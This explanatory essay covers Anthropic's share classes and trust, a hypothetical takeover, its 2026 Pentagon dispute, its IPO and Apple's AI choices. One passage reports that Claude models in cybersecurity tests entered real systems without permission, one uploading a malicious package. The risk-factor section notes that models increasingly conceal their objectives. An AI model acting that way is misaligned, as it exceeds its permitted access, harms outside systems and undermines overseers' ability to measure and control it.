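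Class F shares let the founders keep control while owning little of the company. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that Dario Amodei held only about 2%. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) quotes Anthropic's stated reason, that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Neither new share issues nor gifts dilute the Class F vote, so the founders can give away the 80% of their Anthropic shares that they have pledged without losing control. Rijo found that Dario Amodei also has irrevocable authority to vote the shares held by two charities.

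A majority of the founders in the holding company, Founder LLC, decides how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot agree, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which would let the other stockholders decide. The share expires once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. If only three founders remained, two of them could cast 50.1% of the general votes.

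Once Class F expires, Class A holders will elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then split into three groups serving three-year terms, so new stockholders could replace only some of those directors each year. Companies once widely used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the Class T stock, which has no expiry date and gives the trust no vote on general matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) warns against adding the Class T powers to the founders' 50.1% as if they were parts of one total. The founders control general votes, and the trust fills most board seats.

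**Class E** shares give employees a vote on certain protections in Anthropic's structure. Rijo reports that an employee who joins a competitor loses the shares. Anthropic's employees have a formal vote, which OpenAI's staff lacked in 2023, but they would lose it if they carried out a threat to leave for a rival.

Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, as does Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund, which received about 5% of the company. These shares normally become Class A when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon cannot vote its stake, but it could sell the stake to someone who can. The buyer would gain little power. Suppose hypothetically that Class A made up 70% of the company and the buyer bought a 12% stake from Amazon or Google. Class A would grow to 82% of the company, and the buyer would have 12/82 of its votes, or about 7% of all general votes.

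### The trust and those who can overrule it

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exists because stockholders in a public benefit corporation can replace directors who put the mission above profit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by John Morley and other lawyers involved in the design, explains that the trustees elect a growing number of directors, and eventually a majority. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic says it wanted directors to have the right incentives when their decisions would have effects far beyond the company.

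Anthropic chose the first five trustees. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, for terms of one year. By late October 2026 four of the five seats were filled:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

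None of the trustees made a career in AI safety, though Anthropic lists that field first among their areas of expertise. Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, was one of the original five trustees but left in 2024. The blogger Mowshowitz (thezvi) concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees can hire experts, and people who have run large institutions may be better than researchers at resisting a chief executive. Still, the trust's hardest decisions would probably depend on whether a model is dangerous, and trustees without a safety background would rely heavily on what Anthropic's staff told them.

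The trustees choose directors and give advice but, as Popular AI points out, the S-1 gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to block important company decisions. Both accounts can be true if the trust blocks decisions through the directors it has elected.

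The trust has not always used even this power promptly. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post (loops, 2026), describes the board's seven seats shortly before the listing. Stockholders had chosen three directors, including both Amodeis. The trust was entitled to choose four, a majority, but had filled only three seats, leaving the fourth empty for several months after a director resigned in May. The chief executive could break a tie, provided he had no conflict of interest.

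Critics of the trust worried more about who could get rid of it. Anthropic had disclosed "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company defended them as a way to correct mistakes in an untested design, and said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. It also noted that the right to enforce the trust agreement belonged to the company and groups of long-standing stockholders. A trust with a purpose instead of named beneficiaries needs someone to enforce it, but investors are an odd choice if the purpose is to restrain them.

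The critics later obtained Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware. They reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that the charter showed the voting thresholds for changing the trust but did not resolve their main concerns. They considered the absence of anything worse a small point in the trust's favor. By autumn 2026, loops found, the charter allowed Class T to become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent, so any way to bypass the trustees had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. Anthropic published that agreement with the S-1 on October 26.

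The founders and employees now seem able to overrule the trust by acting together, which is how Mowshowitz reads the filing. This fits the share classes, since Class F gives the founders a majority of general votes and Class E gives employees a separate vote on structural protections. Neither group should therefore be able to overrule the trust alone. How strong the check is depends on how large a majority the employees need, and on whether a successful vote reverses one decision or permanently ends the trust's powers.

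If the rule counts general votes, investors can no longer end the trust on their own, because without the founders they cannot reach even half the votes, let alone a supermajority. Only a rule that counted each class of shares separately could preserve some of investors' old power. While Class F exists, there is therefore little risk that an activist fund will buy enough shares to abolish the trust and then pursue profit, as critics used to warn.

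Fried and Reiter argue for a "kill switch" in investors' hands, but Anthropic appears to have given the switch to insiders. Those insiders are more likely than Wall Street to care about the mission, but they are also the people the trust is meant to supervise. If the trustees wanted to replace Dario Amodei, they would need their directors to act, and the founders and staff might then vote to overrule the trust. Such a vote could have the same effect as the staff letter in OpenAI's crisis.

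The trust may become more powerful with time. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, because the founders will then have no special share to oppose it with. Anthropic has also planned for the trust's disappearance. KSL reports that if someone not bound by the mission acquired the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. That safeguard would be weaker than the trust, because directors picked by the new holder would decide how to balance the public benefit against other interests.

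### A bid for Anthropic

If a large technology company offered 40% more than the $83 a share that investors paid in the public offering, its bid would value Anthropic at about $2 trillion. The bidder would therefore have to pay mostly in its own shares.

The bidder would need an agreement with Anthropic's board, because it could not gain control by buying shares in the market. Even if it acquired every Class A share, including the founders' own, it would have 49.9% of general votes and could not elect a single director against the founders' wishes. Buying out Amazon and Google as well would not increase that percentage.

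Delaware's merger statute requires the board to approve the agreement first. On a full board of seven, the trust elects four directors and the founders normally determine the other three. If those three favored the sale, they would need only one of the trust's four to join them. The trust could replace that director, but only if it learned of the deal before the board voted, so its right to advance notice matters a great deal. The charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to tell the trust in advance if a majority of the shares was about to change hands, or if the company planned to transfer a sufficiently capable model. A buyer would want to know whether the new charter kept that duty.

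The directors would owe their duties to Anthropic, not to the trust or founders who put them on the board. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, they would have to balance the stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and its mission of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Under the MPower ruling, they could refuse a $2 trillion offer because they distrusted the bidder's approach to safety.

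*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports an argument by Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, that Twitter's directors had to sell to Elon Musk in 2022, even if they thought him the wrong person to police public debate, because he offered so much more than their advisers said the company was worth. A public benefit charter is meant to prevent such forced sales. Gadinis may overstate the contrast with ordinary companies, since Delaware courts have let their boards turn down a high bid when they believed a long-term plan would be worth more. But only a board like Anthropic's could give public safety as its sole reason for refusing a bid and defend that in court.

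Somebody would very likely sue. Many investment funds would easily meet the $2 million threshold for challenging how the directors balanced competing interests. Amazon and Google could also sue, because holders of non-voting shares are still stockholders. The directors would probably win, since the statute protects such balancing decisions.

If the board approved the merger, the stockholders would vote on it, and the founders could pass or defeat it with the Class F share alone. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, quotes Anthropic's statement that Founder LLC will "determine the outcome of all matters" put to stockholders generally. The founders would have a financial reason to agree, because the bid would add about $8 billion to the value of each founder's Class A shares, which were worth about $20 billion at the offering price, although they have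 promised to give most of it away. They should receive nothing extra for surrendering control, because Class F has no economic rights.

| | Can block a merger? | Can push one through alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Board majority | Yes | No, stockholders must also approve |
| Founders | Yes, if most of them agree | No, the board must approve first |
| Trust | Through its directors, if they vote together | No |
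| Other Class A holders | Only if the founders deadlock | No |
| Amazon and Google | Not by an ordinary merger vote | No |
| Employees | Only if their limited voting rights cover it | No |

The trust has no general vote on a merger. It would have a direct say only if the charter or the trust agreement gave it a separate right to consent. Delaware's statute gives a class of stock its own vote on charter amendments that harm it, but courts have held that this protection does not automatically cover a merger with the same effect. A clause that forbids changes to Class T "by merger or otherwise" would therefore let the trust veto a deal that abolished the class, but a clause that mentions only amendments might not.

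The founders and employees could also try to overrule the trust first and gain control of its board seats, so that the founders could install directors who favored the sale. This would take longer, and the staff would in effect be voting for a new owner as well as for a payment on any Class A shares they held. Many would gain a fortune. Whether they refused would be the best test of how much the mission matters to them, but no one can know in advance what they would do.

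Porcaro describes a cheaper way to get control that only a government could use. The US government may seize private property if it pays just compensation. To control an ordinary company, it would have to take and pay for more than half the stock. At Anthropic it could take only the Class F and Class T shares, which together control the company and have no claim on its profits. Compensation might be far less than $1.4 trillion, because the other stockholders would keep their shares and the government would pay only for control. Porcaro admits that the idea is novel, that courts might reject it and that engineers could quit. A private bidder can't force anyone to sell those two shares, and it could also lose the engineers, because neither share obliges them to stay.

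## What Anthropic's safety reputation cost and earned in 2026

A bidder for Anthropic would be paying partly for the company's safety reputation, and until recently the value of that reputation was mostly guesswork. Between February and November 2026, Anthropic refused a demand from the US military, dropped some of its safety commitments and sold shares to the public. Each event gave some evidence of how much customers, officials and investors value the reputation.

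### The dispute with the Pentagon

Claude was the first frontier model on the US government's classified networks, where military and intelligence staff used it for analysis, planning and cyber operations. Anthropic's contracts had never allowed its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) objected to mass surveillance because the government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, but that current models were too unreliable to control them.

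In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to require that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use." On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to agree. Amodei wrote that the department had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to force it to remove its limits on Claude's use under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. He pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger and the second implied it was essential. Anthropic refused on February 26.

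The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth announced the label, and OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI took over a contract worth up to $200 million. That evening Amodei wrote an angry internal post, which leaked. He apologized for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) and offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost until the military had a replacement.

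The legal scholar Andrew Muchin Goldblatt uses the episode to compare the two labs' governance. OpenAI had more elaborate legal protections for its mission, but only Anthropic visibly resisted. Goldblatt concludes in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that the difference was "leadership conviction, not corporate form". Comparing two companies is not enough to clearly separate the effects of leadership and corporate form. Amodei was willing to take the risk, but it also helped that Amazon and Google, two of his largest backers, had no votes to punish him with. If Goldblatt is right, though, a buyer that kept Anthropic's charter but replaced its leaders would probably lose the behavior that earned the reputation.

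Hegseth's department used two laws against Anthropic, and the courts have so far split. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the designation under the narrower law. She found "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Lin also blocked Trump's ban and an order by Hegseth that would have barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

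On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the opinion. The designation rests on a 2018 law about the security of government purchases. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its use, and the majority held that this "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said it had no remote switch for turning Claude off. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior in every new version, and that the military cannot keep using an old one forever. Karen Henderson, the dissenting judge, thought the law was aimed at sabotage rather than at a supplier openly enforcing its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands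 or risk the same label.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The label stands unless the court agrees. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the court probably would, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

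The courts also disagree about why the department acted. Lin found that it was punishing Anthropic for its public views on AI safety. The appeals judges accepted that those views were protected speech but found that the department acted because Anthropic had refused the contract term. By their reasoning, a lab with the same opinions and looser usage rules would have kept its contracts, so a new owner of Anthropic could end the dispute by accepting "any lawful use". If Lin is right, the new owner might also have to limit what Anthropic's executives say publicly about AI safety. Until the dispute ends, a buyer that sells software to the military would have to keep Claude out of those products, an inherited duty that falls under D in the pricing formula.

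### What customers did

Anthropic gained consumers within hours. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives daily estimates from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use. Claude's US downloads rose 37% on February 27 and another 51% on February 28, roughly doubling in two days. Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions rose about 60% over the same two days. On March 2, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. ChatGPT's US uninstalls rose 295% on February 28, and its one-star reviews rose 775%.

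These percentages are for an app that was still small. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times larger than Claude's, and after a weekend of bad publicity ChatGPT's daily US users were only 2% below the previous week's level. Claude had also been rising before the dispute became public. It was 124th in Apple's US App Store on January 28 and had climbed roughly 100 places by February 22, two days before Hegseth met Amodei. The dispute took it from the low twenties to first place, which requires far more downloads than the earlier climb.

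Google had no part in the February negotiations, so its Gemini chatbot offers a rough comparison. Gemini's downloads grew 9% over the same days, against a recent daily average of 2%, so wider interest in chatbots, or people leaving ChatGPT, might explain a small part of Claude's rise. Most of the rest probably came from Anthropic's refusal, although Lee notes that Anthropic had also just released a feature for importing a user's memories from another chatbot.

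Those new users' motives are harder to determine. They may have cared about surveillance, disliked Trump, or wanted to punish OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute, who praised Anthropic for standing up to the government for its ethics and its business choices. People could hold any of these views without having an opinion on whether a model might escape its developer's control, which is the kind of safety Anthropic was founded to work on. Lee's figures stop on March 3, so they don't show how many people stayed.

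Businesses matter much more to Anthropic's income. PitchBook put them at 80% of its business in June. The payments company Ramp uses card and invoice payments from more than 50,000 American businesses on its platform to measure what share of them pay each lab. Anthropic's share was 14.3% in October 2025, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, and 19.5% in January 2026, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026). VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) reported 34.4% for April, ahead of OpenAI's 32.3%. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported 43.8% for August.

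| Period | Share of businesses paying Anthropic | Average monthly gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to January 2026 | 14.3% to 19.5% | 1.7 |
| January to March 2026 | 19.5% to 30.6% | 5.6 |
| March to April 2026 | 30.6% to 34.4% | 3.8 |
| April to August 2026 | 34.4% to 43.8% | 2.4 |

Growth was fastest in February and March, the two months that include the dispute, as one would expect if the refusal had impressed business customers. But growth was already speeding up, with a gain of 2.8 points in January alone. Only about five weeks of the February and March figures fall after the refusal, and companies usually take longer to choose software than a person takes to download an app.

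Later figures suggest that customers were responding to the product. In August Anthropic's share grew by only 0.34 points, while Ramp described businesses' adoption of Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, as mediocre. August was also the first month after Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside computer systems, so a damaged reputation may have contributed to the slow growth. Mowshowitz blames the weak third quarter on unpopular models, a strong competing model from OpenAI, and Fable's rules for keeping customers' data. Ramp had warned in the spring, in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, that OpenAI's coding tool did the same tasks more cheaply and that switching cost almost nothing. If the safety reputation earned much loyalty, it should have made customers slower to leave, and Anthropic's share did keep rising slightly during the weak period.

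The data rules are a clearer example of safety costing sales than anything in the Pentagon dispute. To catch people who use a powerful model for cyberattacks, Anthropic wants to examine traffic for suspicious patterns, which requires someone to store it. Many large customers want their supplier to store nothing. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a compromise, worked out with more than 100 customers, that keeps the records in cloud storage the customer controls. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no data retained. Anthropic therefore temporarily accepted weaker monitoring to satisfy businesses, some of which had presumably chosen it because they thought it was careful.

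### Government business, partners and staff

The known contract loss was small for a company of Anthropic's size. Even the full $200 million would be little more than 1% of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Mowshowitz gives for the third quarter of 2026. Reuters reports that Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. But the company is suing over that harm, and in March Amodei had told customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected. Both statements could be true, because a cautious company might avoid a supplier in trouble with the government even if buying from it is legal.

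Amodei wrote that Anthropic had earlier given up several hundred million dollars by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

Amazon and Google both agreed to invest more in Anthropic in the spring, after the designation, and the September announcement lists their clouds and Microsoft's as places where customers can use Claude. Google also signed its own broad agreement with the Pentagon in April, so it could profit from both Anthropic's growth and the military work Anthropic had turned down. Partners with money at stake would probably have stayed with any lab growing so fast, whatever they thought of its principles.

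There is less evidence on recruitment. The State of AI describes an employee named Coxon, who joined in 2026 because of Anthropic's safety reputation and later resigned. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing. His case suggests that a safety reputation can attract people whom the company then struggles to keep, but one resignation doesn't show how common this is. It would help to know what share of candidates chose Anthropic over a better-paid offer elsewhere, before and after February.

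Neither Sensor Tower nor Ramp asked customers why they had switched, and the 2026 market figures mix the effects of safety reputation, model quality and the news. To isolate the effect of safety reputation, a researcher could offer the same model to two randomly chosen groups of buyers, describe the developer's safety record to only one group, and compare what each would pay. Model quality and the news would be the same for both groups.

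### Dropped commitments and break-ins

In the month it refused the Pentagon, Anthropic also gave up the best-known promise in its safety framework. The framework's first version, the Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, required stronger protections for more capable models. If the models got ahead of the protections, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training", as quoted in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Many people took this as a firm promise. One longtime critic recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Ulysses sailing past the sirens. The essay points out that the promise was always weaker, since the text only implied a pause.

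The February revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* removed the company's commitments to pause unilaterally. The version in force since July (Anthropic, 2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry, then covers a safety roadmap and public risk reports, with rules for outside review. An appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors.

As Mowshowitz reads its later prospectus, Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that slowing down works only if the whole industry does it, because a careful lab that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. Anthropic is still willing to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The argument against stopping alone is serious, and Fried and Reiter make a similar one about mission guardians. But Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it was much smaller and had less revenue to lose. A promise to slow down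 only when everyone else does also requires nothing of Anthropic until everyone else agrees.

The two February decisions affect Anthropic's safety reputation in opposite ways. Anthropic refused the Pentagon even though this cost it real business, but it no longer promises a pause in training, which could cost it far more. For a prospective buyer, dropping that promise makes Anthropic less distinctive but also easier to own, since a new owner would inherit fewer obligations to stop work.

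On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered real computer systems without permission during cybersecurity tests, and it later added a fourth. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases, but it judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The company changed its procedures and planned an independent review with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models.

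Publishing such an assessment showed the openness expected of a company with a reputation for safety, but such a company is also expected to avoid the kind of mistake that let the models out. Customers comparing suppliers had little reason to leave over the mistake, since Meta and Google confirmed that their own models had also entered other companies' systems during tests. By September, safety had become a major public issue, yet Primack (2026), in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*, reported that Anthropic was still likely to list its shares that year.

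Commentators disagreed about whether this attention to danger helps the company. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) compares Amodei with airlines, which found that voicing a fear about their own product was worse than saying nothing. The comparison has limits, because airlines sell mainly to passengers, while a bank's security staff may prefer a supplier that describes its failures. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to pursue its business interests aggressively and even to challenge the government. This would explain how the same people could defy the Pentagon and drop the pause in one month with a clear conscience.

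The sharpest public criticism came on November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. A statement organized by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to TNW's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement's main charge was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February revision. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and by November 24 the organizers counted more than 1,000 signers.

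Anthropic had made its case in the prospectus three weeks earlier. By Mowshowitz's account, it said there that using AI to speed up its own AI research is central to its plans, and that it will lose to competitors if it fails to do so. The critics and the company therefore agree about much of what Anthropic is doing, but they disagree about whether a lab can do it and still call itself safe on the grounds that others would do it worse. The signatures cannot resolve that disagreement, and the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster, so they hardly shared one standard of safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with bold stands at substantial sacrifice and a relatively strong safety culture, but he considers that culture inadequate for the danger.

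### Safety in the prospectus

Anthropic presents safety as its purpose on the first pages of the prospectus. It calls its legal form consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". In the section on risks, it also presents safety as a danger to the business, because its models might cause a disaster and its views about disasters might make it enemies.

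Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) picks out several less familiar warnings. Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and increasingly does its safety research, so a misaligned model could damage the work meant to detect misalignment. Models have become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the worst accident.

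The second group of warnings describes the legal risks of Anthropic's safety reputation. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a passage on "disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic says it could face investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. It also warns that the Pentagon dispute could harm its reputation however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic still expects to keep speaking out on AI policy.

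The risk section of Anthropic's IPO prospectus runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Length is a poor measure of candor, because a company that discloses a risk in advance is harder to sue when it happens. *The State of AI* makes the better point that talk of extinction used to have few downsides for Anthropic and helped it stand out, whereas the company can be held liable for what it says in a prospectus. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic tried to sound as normal as possible in the filing, and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The wording is milder than Amodei's estimate, reported by Nolan, of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity.

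### The offering

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 19, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. The stock closed its first day up 17%, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). It fell below the offer price within a week (Terrats, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, 2026), but by December 4 it was around $120, about 45% above the offer price (Fortune, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, 2026).

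Anthropic's valuation in its public offering can't show how much investors value its safety reputation, because nobody can observe the price of the same company without that reputation. OpenAI would be the nearest comparison, but its shares do not trade publicly, and it has different products, customers and contracts. These limits weaken the argument, made before the offering in SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, that a premium valuation would show that the market prefers safety to speed.

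Anthropic's growth could explain a high price even if investors placed no value on its safety reputation. Its third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion was roughly twelve times that of a year earlier. In June, PitchBook called Anthropic the highest-quality AI company approaching the public markets and stressed its $47 billion in annualized revenue, its efficient use of capital, and its more than 1,000 customers worth over $1 million a year each. A safety reputation may have helped win some of those customers. If so, investors paid for it only indirectly, since they would have paid the same for equal revenue won in another way.

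Investors may have paid a high price because they value Anthropic's caution, or because they don't expect the company to sacrifice much for safety. They bought nine months after it dropped its commitments to pause, and an investor who expected it to halt training for a year at the first serious warning would have offered less.

The first weeks of trading don't help to choose between them either. The stock rose the day after the critics' statement, but its criticisms were old and investors could already have accounted for them. The stock then fell below $83 and climbed to about $120 in roughly two weeks. Anthropic's safety practices hardly changed in that time, so most of the movement must have had other causes.

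A more useful test will come if Anthropic unexpectedly holds back a profitable model on safety grounds. Analysts can estimate how much the lost sales should lower the share price. If the price falls by clearly less than that, investors probably think the caution will earn back some of the loss. If it falls by more, they may fear that Anthropic will hold back other models too.

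## Apple's choice to license a model rather than buy a lab

Apple was interested in Claude because it needed a frontier model for products it already sold, whereas the investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November wanted part of its profits. From 2024 onwards, several writers argued that Apple should buy a lab to get such a model, and most of them had Anthropic in mind. In January 2026 Apple agreed to license Google's Gemini instead.

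### What Apple had and what it lacked

In June 2024 Apple promised a new version of its voice assistant, Siri, that would draw on a user's email and messages, understand what was on the screen and operate other apps. MacRumors' *New Siri* (2026) describes the demonstration, in which an iPhone user asked about their mother's flight and lunch plans and Siri found the answers in Mail and Messages. Apple advertised these features with the iPhone 16 before they were ready, and some buyers later sued. In March 2025 Apple postponed the features until 2026. *Apple weighs using Anthropic or OpenAI to power Siri in major reversal* (Babu, 2025) relays a Bloomberg report that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had lost confidence in his head of AI and put another executive in charge of Siri.

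Apple lacked a model that could plan reliably. To answer a question about lunch plans, for example, an assistant has to guess that the reservation is in a message, find it, and check whether it conflicts with a flight in an email. The Apple commentator Gruber (2025) judged Siri to be at least two generations behind Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, which he found about equally good.

Apple had almost everything else. *Google wins big in AI deal with Apple* (Kahn and Nolan, 2026) puts the number of iPhone users at about 1.5 billion. MacDailyNews' *To catch up in AI, Apple may need to make its biggest* (2025) quotes the Bloomberg reporter Mark Gurman as saying that Apple had more than $130 billion in cash. Apple also had its own servers, Private Cloud Compute, for requests that need more computing power than a phone has. An iPhone sends data only to servers running software that Apple has published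 for outside researchers to inspect, and the server deletes the data after answering.

Those servers matter commercially because the new Siri needs more personal data than an ordinary chatbot. To manage someone's day, it needs their messages, calendar and location, and the user can't see where that data goes. A company that people already trust can therefore ask for more access and build a more useful product. It also has more to lose, since a leak from Siri could hurt iPhone sales. Axios' *Apple could win the AI race without running* (2026) lists Apple's reputation for privacy among the reasons the company may profit from AI without spending heavily on it.

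### The case for buying Anthropic

*It's time for Apple to buy—not build—its way into AI* (Oreskovic, 2024) argued that Apple had started too late to build a leading model from scratch and should buy a large company with a working product. It named Anthropic as the first candidate. In March 2025, the technology writer M.G. Siegler also put Anthropic first in *Five "Game Change" AI Deals for Apple*. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion at the time, and Siegler guessed that an offer would need to exceed $100 billion. He saw potential for "cultural and mentality overlap" but thought a deal very unlikely. Two months later, the software developer Reece (2025) made a similar case, presenting the purchase as insurance in case a new device displaces the iPhone.

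Siegler returned to the idea of Apple buying Anthropic in early 2026, after a February funding round valued Anthropic at $380 billion. He conceded at the start of *Apple's Hail Mary, Anthropic's Savior* that Apple won't do it. In April, he argued in *Serious About Computing?* that the purchase would make Apple ready for AI immediately and give Anthropic all the resources it needed and protection from a hostile government. He adapted the computer scientist Alan Kay's maxim that people who are serious about software should make their own hardware, writing that perhaps people who are serious about computing should now make their own AI.

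In *Apple Should Buy Anthropic (But Likely Won’t)*, Sparks also argued that the two companies' values "rhyme", though they are not identical. Anthropic had taken a principled stand on safety, and Apple presents itself as a company that cares how technology affects people.

The argument about Apple's own needs has held up best. The argument about resources is much weaker now, because Anthropic expected to have well over $200 billion in cash after its listing, more than Gurman counted at Apple. It was doubtful from the start that Apple could protect Anthropic from the government, because a new owner that kept Anthropic's usage rules would inherit its dispute with the Pentagon. Apple might lobby more effectively than Anthropic, but an angry administration would also have a much larger company to punish.

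Anthropic would also have cost Apple far more than any company it has bought. Gurman (2025), in *Apple executives have held internal talks about buying AI startup Perplexity*, notes that Apple's largest purchase is still the headphone maker Beats, for $3 billion in 2014. Anthropic was worth about 20 times that in March 2025 and 127 times that in February 2026. By December 4, with its shares near $120, Anthropic was worth roughly $2.1 trillion, or 700 times the price of Beats.

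Apple could have paid $100 billion mostly in cash, but it would have to pay $2.1 trillion mostly in its own shares. If Apple were worth $5 trillion and paid entirely in new stock, Anthropic's owners would hold about 30% of the combined company. An investor with 12% of Anthropic, the most that Amazon may own, would hold about 3.5% of Apple. Google would also become an Apple shareholder. These figures exclude any premium and assume that Anthropic's founders and trustees would agree to a sale.

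Anthropic grew by selling to businesses, largely through Amazon's and Google's clouds and with their chips. Those two companies might have been less generous to a subsidiary of Apple, so a successful Apple bid in 2025 might not have produced the same twentyfold gain.

### Whether the two reputations fit

Apple and Anthropic have both publicly refused a government demand. In 2016 Apple refused to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino mass shooters, arguing that a tool to unlock it would put everyone else's phone at risk. Anthropic's stand against the Pentagon reminded the podcaster Alex Kantrowitz of that case, according to Siegler's *AI in a Time of War*. The two companies' concerns overlap mainly on surveillance, and Amodei's objection to mass surveillance would fit in Apple's advertising.

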